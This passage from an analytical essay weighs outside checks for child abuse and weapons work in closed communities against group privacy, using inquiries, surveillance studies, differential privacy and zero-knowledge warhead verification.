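Most religious communities are nothing like these, but some still hide abuse. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse examined 38 religious organisations in England and Wales for a 2021 report. It could not determine how common abuse was, partly because many of them kept poor records. Children often lacked the words to describe sexual abuse because nobody discussed sex with them. Families feared dishonour, and some leaders urged victims to forgive or to keep quiet outside the community. The inquiry recommended that every such organisation have a child-protection policy. It also recommended that the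 law treat any place where a child gets most of her education as a school, because some full-time religious institutions taught no secular subjects and so escaped inspection.

Communities can know about alleged abuse without reporting it to outside authorities. In 2015 an Australian royal commission heard that the Jehovah's Witnesses held files on 1,006 alleged abusers going back to 1950 and had reported none of them to the police.

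The main investigations described here began with a false call, a stranger on a highway, a hidden camera and four runaways, and none began with a routine official visit. These cases make routine checks look less effective than they are, because abuse that a teacher notices early seldom becomes international news. But in each case the authorities went from knowing very little about the children to removing all or many of them at once. A community that refuses every small check may be exposing itself to a mass removal like the one in Texas.

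### Seeing every child regularly

A shared authority could instead make sure that someone from outside the community sees every child from time to time. This is monitoring whether or not anyone suspects harm, but it happens at known times and places and need not take place in the home.

School is the most common example. The economists Jason Baron, Ezra Goldstein and Cullen Wallace estimated that when Florida closed its schools in the spring of 2020, the state received about 15,000 fewer allegations of child maltreatment over two months than expected, a fall of 27 per cent. Many of the missing allegations would have been unfounded, but some would have been true, and children were probably under more strain than usual at home.

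Noticing abuse does not by itself protect a child, as the death of Sara Sharif in England showed. Her teachers saw bruises and alerted the council in March 2023. The council soon closed the case, and in April her father took her out of school to educate her at home. In August a council officer tried to visit but went to the family's old address, and Sara, who was ten, died the next day. A jury convicted her father and stepmother of murder in 2024.

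English councils estimated that parents were educating about 111,700 children at home in autumn 2024, but parents who had never enrolled a child in school did not then have to tell anyone. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which the British government introduced that December, proposed a compulsory register in every council area. Parents would also need the council's consent to withdraw a child from school if the child was under a child-protection inquiry or plan. The rule as introduced would not have helped Sara, because the council had already closed her case. In about a dozen American states, parents who educate their children at home still do not have to notify the authorities.

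A register records that a child exists and who is teaching her, but not how anyone treats her. It may be most useful for finding children who have dropped off every other list. The case for anything stricter often rests on weak statistics. Connecticut's child advocate found in 2018 that 36 per cent of children withdrawn from school for home education in six districts came from families with at least one earlier report of suspected abuse or neglect. But the authorities investigate roughly the same share of all American children at some point before they turn eighteen. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the comparison gives little reason to suspect home educators in general.

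How much a contact reveals depends on how often it happens, how closely someone looks, and whether she is willing to report. The rates in this table are invented:

| Contact with an outsider | Chance of a report each time | Chance of a report within a year of continuing abuse |
|---|---|---|
| School, 190 days a year | 0.5% | 61% |
| A weekly class, 38 times a year | 0.5% | 17% |
| Two medical checks a year | 20% | 36% |
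| The weekly class and both checks | as above | 47% |

The first row does not apply on Tern Island, where parents teach their own children. A school staffed by church members might leave the chance of a report close to zero, because the teachers would probably own rods themselves. Even the weekly class would raise the risk above the one in ten that should deter the farmer.

Alexander's Archipelago has a class that tells children they may leave their communities. Slate Star Codex defends it by arguing that exit cannot protect an abused child who is too young to know she may leave, or who believes that leaving would betray her family. Alexander meant the class to inform children, but its teacher would also see every child each week and notice who had stopped coming. The Amish have accepted something similar. Under a Pennsylvania plan that the judges in Wisconsin v. Yoder discussed, Amish teenagers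 attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and kept a journal of their work at home. The fathers' lawyer suggested the same plan for Wisconsin, but officials rejected it. The teacher in the Pennsylvania plan was Amish, so an authority that wanted such a class to detect abuse would have to ask for a teacher from outside the community.

Medical checks can begin before a child is old enough for lessons. English councils must offer families five reviews by a health visitor, from late pregnancy until the child is about two and a half. A nurse at Tern Island's clinic could see each of the 600 or so youngest children for twenty minutes twice a year, which would take about 400 hours annually. She would have a good chance of noticing marks left by a rod, but not of detecting insults or a missed meal.

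Nurses may also prevent some abuse. In a trial in Elmira, New York, David Olds and colleagues sent nurses to visit some first-time mothers during pregnancy and the child's first two years. Over the next fifteen years, those mothers had about half as many confirmed reports of abuse or neglect as mothers no nurse had visited. A later English trial of a similar programme found more recorded concerns among the visited families, probably because nurses were there to notice problems. A rise in reports after a new check can therefore be a sign that the check is working.

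### Making people report

A law can oblige teachers, doctors or clergy to pass on what they see. Western Australia began to require this for child sexual abuse in 2009, and Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the years before and after. Reports from the professions concerned rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and cases that investigators confirmed rose from 160 to 327. The law roughly doubled the number of abused children whom the authorities identified, at a cost of about eleven extra reports for each extra confirmed case:

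(2,448 − 662) / (327 − 160) ≈ 10.7.

That looks worthwhile for sexual abuse, provided officials treat the other ten families gently. Extending the duty to report to everybody seems to add less. Grace Ho and colleagues compared American states in 2017 and found no sign that states requiring all adults to report identified more physical abuse than states requiring only certain professionals to do so.

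The English inquiry's final report in 2022 recommended mandatory reporting and making it a crime not to report known abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would require people who work with children in England to report sexual abuse that they witness or hear about from the child or the abuser. Unlike the inquiry's proposal, the bill would not make it a crime to stay silent, only to stop someone else from reporting.

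Religious communities object most strongly when the duty to report abuse covers confession. In 2025 Washington State added clergy to its list of mandatory reporters and made no exception for confession. Catholic bishops sued, and a federal judge blocked that part of the law in July. In October the state agreed not to enforce it, though priests must still report abuse they learn of outside confession. The authorities probably lose little information under this compromise, since an abuser who expected his priest to go to the police would be unlikely to confess.

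### Adults who cannot speak for themselves

Reporting also fails when nobody acts on it. In 2011 an undercover BBC reporter filmed staff slapping and taunting patients with learning disabilities at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol. A former senior nurse had already warned the national regulator, which did not follow up. Eleven staff later pleaded guilty, and six went to prison.

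Adults like these do not pass through a school, so an authority would have to arrange to see them. In England, care homes and hospitals must apply for permission before they confine someone who cannot consent, and an independent assessor then visits. The idea is sound, but in 2023–24 councils received more than 330,000 applications and completed only about a fifth of the standard ones within the legal limit of 21 days. Tern Island might have thirty or forty such adults, few enough for one visitor to see. The visitor would still have to find the woman tied to the chair, whose son is unlikely to apply for permission. The clinic could tell the visitor which patients have severe dementia and nothing else about them.

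### What investigations cost

Child-protection systems in rich countries already work roughly as this section proposes, and in the United States they investigate many families without confirming abuse or neglect. In 2023, state agencies looked into the treatment of about 3.1 million children, 4 per cent of the country's total, and confirmed abuse or neglect of about 546,000, fewer than one in five of those investigated. But investigators can miss abuse as well as wrongly confirm it. Patricia Kohl, Melissa Jonson-Reid and Brett Drake found in 2009 that families whom investigators had cleared were about as likely to come to their attention again as families with a confirmed case.

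An annual investigation rate of four per cent reaches a much larger share of children over the course of childhood. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37 per cent of American children experience an investigation before they turn eighteen, including 53 per cent of Black children and 28 per cent of white children. An investigation usually means that a stranger questions the child, often at school, and inspects the home, with the unspoken possibility that she will take the child away. If the shared authority investigated at the American rate, more than a third of Tern Island's children would go through this, and the elders would be right to call it surveillance.

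The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts calls the American child welfare system "family policing" and argues in *Torn Apart* (2022) that it should be abolished. In her account, officials mistake poverty for neglect, and an empty refrigerator counts against a mother who needs money for food. Poor families also rely more on public clinics, schools and benefit offices, where staff have to report suspected neglect, while richer parents can buy help from people who are less likely to report them. Parents who fear being reported may avoid the doctor, which leaves their children less safe. Roberts would spend the system's money on housing, health care and income support instead.

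Much of this is persuasive, but the racial gap does not come only from biased reporting. Federal figures for 2023 show that Black children died from abuse or neglect at about three times the rate of white children, and officials are less likely to overlook or invent a death than a bruise. Roberts could reply that poverty explains most of the difference, and that giving families money would reduce it more than inspections would. But money would not have stopped Warren Jeffs from abusing children in his community.

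A harm floor would avoid part of the American problem because it is narrower. Most confirmed cases in the United States involve neglect, which the floor does not cover, so the authority would have no reason to check whether a family keeps enough food at home. It could still act when a parent deliberately starved a child. It should also send people who know the community, since a visitor from a secular island might mistake plain clothes and long prayers for signs of harm. Texas has changed its rules since the raid on the ranch, and in 2023 it stopped accepting anonymous reports. This discourages malicious callers, though "Sarah" gave a name, and it may also deter a frightened neighbour from reporting harm. A better safeguard would be to check a report by the least intrusive means available, such as a routine clinic appointment, before anyone visits the home.

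The nurse at the clinic would need a short, public list of what she must report. If the boy's parents expect her to report an untidy kitchen or an unvaccinated baby, they will keep him at home whenever his bruises show. They have more reason to bring him if they know that she treats his asthma, says nothing about their religion and has to report only serious injuries. They may still keep him away after a bad beating, but a missed appointment gives her a reason to ask to see him.

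## Does a community have its own claim to privacy?

The nurse's short list keeps each family's religion out of her reports, but the elders of Tern Island could still object to what she reveals about the island as a whole. Suppose she tells a researcher, without naming anyone, that one in five mothers there takes antidepressants. Newspapers elsewhere might decide that the church makes women miserable, and strangers would pity even mothers who had never taken the drugs.

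A community's own claim to privacy would be a claim to group privacy, meaning privacy that belongs to a group, or to people as members of one, beyond what each person has alone. Writers disagree about whether the claim belongs to the group or to its members, and the answer affects who may give it up.

### Whose privacy is it?

The least controversial view is that a community's claim to privacy is just the sum of its members' claims. Each islander may keep her letters and medical records to herself, so an authority that read everyone's letters would wrong three thousand people. On this view, each islander can also waive her own claim, so if every mother agreed to release anonymous figures, the elders would have no grounds to object.

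The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein thought this left out the privacy people need when they are together. A penitent tells a priest things she hides from everyone else, and she would stop if a court could make him repeat them. The privacy still belongs to individuals, but they have it only in association with one another. Bloustein thought the public had an interest in this shared privacy because it holds the social structure together, much as individual privacy protects a person's integrity.

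The US Supreme Court protected something similar in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the NAACP, the country's main Black civil rights organisation, and a state judge ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The NAACP produced its other records but withheld the names, and the judge fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. Members whose names had come out earlier had lost jobs and received threats, so the justices expected disclosure to drive people away. They let the NAACP assert its members' rights because a member who sued to keep her membership secret would have had to reveal it.

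Thirty years earlier, the same court had let New York demand the membership list of the Ku Klux Klan. The justices distinguished that case by pointing to the Klan's violence and intimidation. A group's privacy therefore depended partly on what its members did to other people, which would also be a sensible rule for an archipelago.

A stronger view gives the right to the group itself. Floridi, in *Big Data and Large Numbers of People*, compares group privacy to a people's right of self-determination, which a people holds as a group. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, ask whether we can move from the members' privacy ("their" privacy) to the group's own ("its" privacy). On the stronger view, a group's privacy is like the heaviness of a pile of light objects, a property of the whole that the individual objects lack. A football club, for instance, may want to hide a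 player's personal troubles from its rivals for reasons different from the player's own.

The stronger view becomes less plausible for groups that exist only in a database. Taylor and colleagues observe that software often creates the group it exposes, by sorting people by a property that interests the analyst. They think such a group can have a claim even if nobody in it knows about the sorting. Mittelstadt (2017), in *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics*, also defends the privacy interests of groups that algorithms assemble. Other philosophers reply that people who only share a trait have no way of deciding anything together. If smokers had had a collective right to block inferences about smokers, they could have stopped the research that linked smoking to cancer.

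Tern Island avoids this difficulty because its people know who belongs and have a council that can decide for them. But if the right belongs to the island, the council can waive it, and could accept a camera in the church over the objections of a third of the congregation. Members would still need their own claims to refuse. A group right is therefore safest as an addition to individual claims, so that an outsider needs the council's consent for facts about the island and a person's consent for facts about her.

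Courts have mostly limited privacy claims to individuals. According to Taylor and colleagues, the European Convention on Human Rights allows groups of people to complain, but the European Court of Human Rights has stopped accepting complaints from groups. Between 2002 and the time Taylor and colleagues wrote, the court had let companies and other legal persons rely on the right to privacy in only about ten cases.

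### Opacity and legibility

The Martinican poet Édouard Glissant defended a different kind of claim in *Poetics of Relation* (1990), a right to opacity, which lets people live alongside others without first making themselves transparent to them. He argued that people who set out to understand a foreign culture usually measure it against their own, and accept it only once they have reduced it to something familiar. He thought opacity was compatible with trade, friendship and mixing between cultures.

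The elders could use this right to refuse a questionnaire about why women cover their hair. It helps them much less against an inspector who wants to know whether the laboratory is altering a virus, since he can count the incubators without forming a view of the church. Glissant's idea is therefore fairly compatible with an authority that asks narrow questions, but it would count strongly against one that wanted to understand the islanders to predict which of them were dangerous.

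In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott explains why governments want transparency. He calls a society legible when officials can read it from their desks. Villagers may know who farms which field, but a tax collector from the capital does not, so states have imposed maps, permanent surnames and standard measures. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from a printed catalogue. Tanzania moved millions of farmers into planned villages in the 1970s, partly so that officials could reach them with services and instructions. Harvests suffered because the planners knew less about the soil than the farmers did.

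Scott does not claim that legibility is always bad. Officials need it to vaccinate people and to carry out an annual headcount that reveals a missing islander. He thinks the great disasters also required an ambitious plan to remake society, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. An authority confined to two rules should have no such plan, but its next leaders might, and they would inherit its records.

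Scott's most disturbing example is a map that the Amsterdam statistics office made in 1941, during the German occupation. Each dot stood for ten Jews, so the map showed where Jews lived without identifying any individual. The deportations did not depend on the map, because the occupiers also had a population register with names, but it shows how dangerous anonymous information about a group can be.

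### Why hiding each person does not hide the group

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is one of the strongest methods for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. The publisher adds random noise so that the results look much the same whether or not any one person's record is included. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of records that differ in one person, and *M* is the method of publication, then for every set of possible results *S*

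Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so one woman's record can make any result at most 11 per cent more likely.

Suppose Tern Island has 600 mothers, 120 of whom take antidepressants. The standard way to publish that count with ε = 0.1 adds random noise, which leaves the result within 30 of the truth about 95 per cent of the time. The published figure would probably be between 90 and 150, or 15 to 25 per cent of the mothers. It would pose little risk to any one mother, but newspapers could still print their story about the miserable church.

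The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of people it has to cover. For a group of *k* people, ε becomes *k* × ε. For 500 people it is

500 × 0.1 = 50,

and e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. A promise that the group's records will make no result more than five thousand billion billion times likelier is no practical protection. To give 500 people together the protection that one person had, the publisher would have to add 500 times as much noise. More often than not, the count of antidepressant users would then be wrong by over 3,000, on an island with 600 mothers.

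The inventors of the method intended this, because they wanted researchers to learn facts about populations, including facts those populations might dislike, without learning whether a given person had contributed. A stranger who reads the figure and then meets a mother from Tern Island will think she is slightly more likely to take antidepressants, even if she refused to give the nurse her data. Puri (2020), in *A Theory of Group Privacy*, argues on similar grounds that people can lose control over their social identity while remaining anonymous.

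In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon. The members understood that the blood was for a study of diabetes, but researchers later used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Some of this work contradicted the tribe's account of where it came from. Removing the donors' names would not have protected the tribe, because the papers were about the Havasupai. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood.

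The Indigenous data sovereignty movement wants Indigenous peoples to govern such data themselves. First Nations in Canada have used the principles of ownership, control, access and possession since the late 1990s. In 2019 an international Indigenous network published the CARE principles, under which data should bring collective benefit and the people concerned should have authority over it. Both sets of principles cover more than secrecy, since a people may want researchers to study diabetes among its members but also want a say in what else they study with the same blood samples.

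A shared authority could adopt much of this. Tern Island might keep its own birth records and clinic data, provide the information that the harm floor requires, and refuse to give researchers the rest. But if the council holds the only records of injured children, it could lose or alter them. The nurse would need a copy that the elders could not change, and the right to report what it contains.

### What watching does to the watched

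Surveillance can change how members of a community treat one another. The best evidence comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, recruited ordinary people to inform on their friends and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether people from heavily watched places were worse off after the regime fell.

A simple comparison would mislead, because the Stasi might have recruited most heavily where people were already discontented. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany was highly centralised and its districts had little power of their own, so these counties lived under nearly the same government. But the Stasi's district offices could decide how intensively to spy, so levels of surveillance differed across the border. To remove the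 influence of purely local conditions, the economists also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They then used a survey that had followed East Germans since June 1990, sorting people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

In the 1980s, an average of 0.38 per cent of a county's population were active informers, ranging from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. On Tern Island that would be about eleven people, with a range of four to thirty-one. The table gives the estimated effect of increasing surveillance by one standard deviation, which would mean about four more informers on the island.

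| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

People from the more heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and more willing to retaliate when wronged. In the journal version of the study, Lichter and colleagues again found persistently lower trust.

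Stasi surveillance reduced each person's trust in others only slightly, but it did so even among people on whom nobody had informed. This supports Bloustein's view that relationships between people need protecting. Counting only the individuals whose secrets the Stasi collected would leave out this harm.

The study measures the effect of the Stasi as a whole, including the arrests and ruined careers that followed from its files, so it does not isolate the effect of observation alone. It also compares counties with more informers to counties with fewer, since every county had some. The method of spying probably matters a great deal, because an informer gives people a reason to suspect their friends, while a camera above a laboratory bench does not. The evidence is strongest against paying islanders to report on one another.

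New York is an example from a place with elected politicians and independent courts. After the attacks of September 2001, the city's police department set up a secret unit to map where Muslims lived, ate and prayed. The unit worked from a list of 28 "ancestries of interest". In another of the department's operations, an agent recorded how many times a day Muslim students prayed on a rafting trip. The Associated Press exposed the programme in 2011.

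For *Mapping Muslims* (MACLC, CLEAR and AALDEF, 2013), two legal groups then interviewed 57 Muslims, nearly all from the city, at the request of a Muslim civil liberties coalition. All of them described some harm. Some had stopped talking about politics in cafés, or had told their children to keep away from Muslim student societies. Some avoided converts and other newcomers at the mosque in case they were informants. Some hesitated to report crimes to the police, even hate crimes. This reluctance would especially weaken a harm floor that relied on complaints, because a woman who thinks the authority is spying on her church is less likely to report her husband to it for abuse.

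The groups opposed the programme, found many of the people they interviewed through their own contacts, and had no comparison group. So their interviews are good evidence of the kinds of harm surveillance can do but weak evidence of how many Muslims suffered them. The evidence of benefit is weaker still. Thomas Galati, the head of the department's intelligence division, testified in 2012 that he had not made any leads from the unit's reports since he arrived in 2006. City officials credited police surveillance with stopping 14 terrorist plots. MACLC, CLEAR and AALDEF replied that only three were real potential plots and that the spying had prevented none of those three.

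Throughout this period, court-imposed rules against excessive surveillance required the department to have written grounds before investigating political activity, and to stop or seek fresh approval by a deadline. The city's inspector general for the police checked a sample of cases for OIG-NYPD's *An Investigation of NYPD's Compliance with Rules Governing Investigations of Political Activity* (2016). About 95 per cent of them concerned people mostly associated with Muslims or political activity associated with Islam, according to Religion Clause's *Investigation Says NYPD Does Not Stick To Guidelines In Surveilling Muslims* (2016). Brooklyn Eagle's *Inspector General* (2016) reports that he thought the police had valid reasons to open the investigations. But they often continued past the deadline without proper permission, and they never adequately explained why they extended cases that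 had turned up no evidence of a crime.

The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that had sued the department, disputes even the favourable part. It says its lawyers saw records of investigations that the police had no good reason to open. A settlement of that case and an older one gave a civilian representative a place in the department's reviews of such investigations. A shared authority could easily do something similar by including someone from the watched community when officials decide whether to extend an investigation.

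### Can leaders use group privacy to hide abuse?

The elders who object to cameras at prayer may also be protecting the farmer. Religious leaders have told victims to keep quiet outside the community, and the main objection to recognising any right of group privacy is that it would give them a respectable reason for doing so.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka answers much of this question in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions. An external protection shields a group from the decisions of the society around it, as when a law stops outsiders from buying up a tribe's land. An internal restriction limits what the group's own members may do, usually in the name of tradition. Kymlicka supports many external protections and thinks liberals should oppose internal restrictions on basic freedoms. He is cautious about opposing them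 by force but accepts intervention against gross and systematic abuses such as slavery or mass torture, a list that overlaps a good deal with the harm floor.

For privacy, the distinction depends on whom the elders are trying to control. If they keep an official out of the church, they are protecting the congregation from an outsider, but if they stop the niece from writing to the authority, they are restricting her. Group privacy can justify the first but not the second, because she has the right to tell others what the farmer did to her. The elders also cannot claim group privacy on the community's behalf against a member who thinks the community is the problem.

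Some rules protect members' privacy and also conceal serious harm. Suppose the church forbids members to tell outsiders anything they hear at its weekly confession meeting. The rule lets a man admit that he drinks without outsiders finding out, but it also forbids a woman to report that she heard the farmer admit to holding a captive in the outbuilding. The authority could let the rule stand except where it would stop someone from reporting a breach of the harm floor. The church could then still expel a member for publishing its prayers or a neighbour's drinking, but no one could punish the woman for reporting the captive. The exception would have to protect honest mistakes, because people would seldom be certain of a breach and might otherwise wait until they were.

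Kymlicka's distinction is less useful for deciding when to investigate. If the niece never gets a letter out, the authority must get past the protection that keeps officials away to find out that somebody is restricting her. The elders will make the same argument about the sanctity of the home whether or not they are hiding her. Group privacy can therefore justify choosing the least intrusive check, such as the short private interview, but not forgoing checks altogether.

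### Peoples who want no contact

A few peoples cannot safely receive even a visit. Scores of Indigenous groups in the Amazon and the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean have no regular contact with outsiders. Many avoid strangers because their grandparents met slave-raiders or rubber gatherers, and some shoot arrows at people who approach. They also have little immunity to common infections. The Panará of Brazil numbered several hundred before officials made contact in 1973, and by 1975 only 79 were left.

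Brazil stopped seeking contact with isolated Indigenous groups in 1987. Its Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, now looks for signs of them from the air and on the ground, and tries to keep loggers and missionaries off their land. The technology restriction is compatible with this policy, since people without metalworking will not engineer a plague. The harm floor is harder to reconcile with it, because the floor is supposed to protect every child in every community, including these.

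Brazilians have argued about this question in the case of infanticide. Missionaries, anthropologists and Indigenous people have described some Amazonian groups killing newborns, often twins or children with disabilities. Nobody has reliable figures. In the best-known case, a Suruwahá woman named Muwaji refused to let her disabled daughter die and left with her to get medical treatment. A 2007 bill named after her would have required anyone who knew of a child at risk to notify the authorities or face prosecution. If the parents or the group persisted, a judge could have temporarily removed the child. The lower house of Congress passed an amended version in 2015 and sent it to the Senate.

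Supporters of the bill said that an Indigenous child had the same right to life as any other. The Brazilian Anthropological Association opposed it, and critics argued that it would brand whole peoples as child-killers on poor evidence and give missionaries an excuse to move in. The anthropologist Rita Segato, who testified against the bill in 2007, argued that a state that had failed to protect these peoples from invasion and disease was in no position to police them. She wanted the state to restore their ability to settle their own disputes, and expected members who opposed the practice to change it from within.

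Segato's argument is strong against a system of patrols and removals but weaker in the case of Muwaji, who could not wait for her people to change their minds. For groups already in contact, an authority can help a parent who asks, pay for the treatment and protect her if she wants to go home. None of this requires officials to watch other families. Group privacy also could not cover killing a newborn, since the child has consented to nothing.

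An isolated group is different, mainly because of what a visit might do. Suppose that 200 people live in one and that an inspection has a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic that kills a third of them. The expected loss is

0.2 × 200 / 3 ≈ 13 lives.

If the group killed one newborn every two years, and a single visit somehow ended the practice permanently, it would take about 27 years for the lives saved to equal the expected deaths from the visit. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If quarantine and vaccines cut the chance of an epidemic to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall below one life, and the lives saved would offset it in under two years. The people's wish to be left alone would still count against the visit, but it would be hard to rank it above the lives of children who had never expressed that wish.

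A single visit would not be enough to end a harm. Strangers who did not speak the language would have to stay for months or come back repeatedly, and each return would renew the risk. For now the authority does less harm by guarding the boundary and preparing for people who cross it themselves. In 2014 several members of an isolated group walked into an Ashaninka village in western Brazil and caught influenza. A government medical team treated them before they went back to the forest.

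## Can an inspector confirm compliance and learn nothing else?

Communities object to inspectors partly because inspectors learn things that have nothing to do with compliance. An official who inspects the laboratory on Tern Island also sees who goes to church. If he could learn only whether the island complies with the technology restriction, the elders would have much less reason to keep him out, and premise 5, that surveillance destroys autonomy, would be much weaker. Managed access partly achieves this by letting the hosts hide some things from the inspector. Cryptographers and physicists have devised stricter methods.

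### Dogs, phone records and growth medium

In a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, the researcher Ben Garfinkel describes a police officer and a bag that may contain a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. If he instead uses a bomb-sniffing dog that barks only at explosives, he learns the one fact he needs, and the owner can see that he used a dog and hear whether it barked. Garfinkel thinks people spend too much time debating how much privacy to trade for security, and too little looking for tools, like the dog, that make the trade-off less severe.

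Real detection dogs are less precise. In 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues tested 18 dogs and their handlers in rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. Most searches produced at least one alert, often where the researchers had led the handlers to expect one.

Garfinkel's main digital equivalent is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate something from their combined records without showing them to one another. Suppose a man robs three banks. The police could collect the records of every phone near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for one that appears on all three lists. A method from 2014 would give them only the names on all three lists. Garfinkel also mentions a way of comparing companies' private accounts to find tax fraud, which he believed the Estonian government had used.

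The simplest version is a sum. Suppose three suppliers sell growth medium to Tern Island, and the authority wants to know the total without learning what each one sold. Each supplier splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the other two suppliers. It then adds up the parts it holds and publishes the result. The authority adds the three published results to get the total.

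| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Secret sales (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 71 | −12 | −39 | 20 |
| Supplier B | −25 | 64 | −9 | 30 |
| Supplier C | 18 | −40 | 72 | 50 |
| Published sum | 64 | 12 | 24 | 100 |

The published sums add up to 100 litres, the true total. If the sheep vaccine needs only 40, the authority has a reason to ask questions. Supplier A has seen one of B's parts, −25, but learns nothing about B's sales from it because B chose it at random.

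### What a precise check needs

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel also co-wrote, gives a general theory of this kind of arrangement. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The paper divides this task into five parts.

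*Input privacy* means that people can use information without seeing it, as the suppliers do with one another's sales. *Output privacy* means that nobody can work out the secret inputs from the result. The sum only partly provides output privacy, because A and B could together subtract their own sales from the total to find C's. Differential privacy can help by adding random noise to the result.

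*Input verification* checks where the information came from. A digital signature can show that supplier A sent a figure, but A may still have lied about its sales. *Output verification* checks that the right calculation was done, and done correctly. *Flow governance* determines who may change the arrangement, for example by asking the suppliers a new question.

Flow governance probably matters most to a community that distrusts the authority, because an inspector who could ask any questions he liked would eventually learn whatever he wanted, even if the answers were only yes or no. Twelve such answers are enough to single out any one of three thousand islanders, since 2¹² = 4,096.

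One way to control the questions is to split the key that unlocks the answers. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, gives one point on it to each of three parties, and erases the rest. The authority gets (1, 10), the island's council gets (2, 13) and a court gets (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and find the key where it crosses the *y*-axis. One point alone fits every possible key, so the authority can unlock nothing until the council or the court agrees.

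Trask and colleagues think such tools help with two old problems. The bundling problem is that people often cannot prove one fact without revealing others. A driving licence that proves someone is old enough to enter a bar also shows her name and address, whereas a digital credential could prove only her age. The recursive oversight problem is that an overseer who reads sensitive records becomes one more person who can misuse them. The tools could let an auditor run tests on records she cannot read. But Trask and colleagues concede that nobody can truly solve the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can pass it on.

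Nielsen has a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers this partly as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if well-intentioned people built the AI.

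Nielsen is encouraged that most surveillance systems are badly designed, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. The systems usually have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives, and often face no competition. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the American National Security Agency seem to have done with all they know. This is weak evidence that surveillance can be guaranteed safe, since a worse government could do far more harm with the same records. Nielsen does not offer a design for a better system, and says developing one would take extensive work.

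### Checking a warhead without measuring it

The most fully developed example comes from arms control. Inspectors verifying a limit on warheads may have to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but no government will show them how it is built. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed an inspection method that never measures secret design information, so there is none to hide afterwards.

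Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes a nuclear inspection protocol adapted from a game. Alice has two cups containing the same number of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they match without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the secret number. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. If he finds 100 in each, he has good evidence that the cups matched, but he still doesn't know how many marbles they held.

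With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The host places the object in a neutron beam, and detectors behind it count some of the neutrons that get through. Suppose one detector would record 1,000 with nothing in the way and 620 behind a genuine warhead. Only the host knows the 620. Before the inspection, he exposes the detector to neutrons until it has recorded 380. A genuine warhead then brings the total to

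380 + 620 = 1,000,

which is what the inspector would have seen from an empty detector with no warhead there. A fake that lets 540 through brings the total to 920, and she knows that something is wrong.

The host could try to cheat by preloading 460 for the fake, since 460 + 540 is also 1,000. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a reference warhead she trusts and randomly chooses which detector to use with each object.

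| Inspector's choice | Total for the reference warhead | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing the host wanted | 380 + 620 = 1,000 | 460 + 540 = 1,000 |
| The opposite pairing | 460 + 620 = 1,080 | 380 + 540 = 920 |

A dishonest host escapes detection half the time. If they repeat the test five times with newly loaded detectors, his chance of escaping every time falls to (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Glaser (2015) gives similar figures in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, with the inspector's confidence rising from 50 per cent after one round to 95 per cent after five. An honest host loads every detector identically, so he doesn't care which one the inspector picks. A dishonest host also risks exposing his secrets, because totals of 1,080 and 920 reveal something about the objects.

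Even the random error in the counts could reveal the design. Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the average, so a total of 1,000 will often be off by about 32. If the host could load exactly 380 every time, only the warhead's 620 would vary, and the typical error would be about 25. An inspector who saw enough totals could work out the 620. The preload therefore has to vary in the same way as the warhead's count. The inspector then sees only numbers that she could have produced herself with a random-number generator, which is why the method counts as "zero-knowledge".

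Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea at a Princeton laboratory. Instead of a warhead, they used an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. Their seven detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors had no electronics for either side to tamper with. Over ten exposures, each detector should have collected about 1,200 bubbles.

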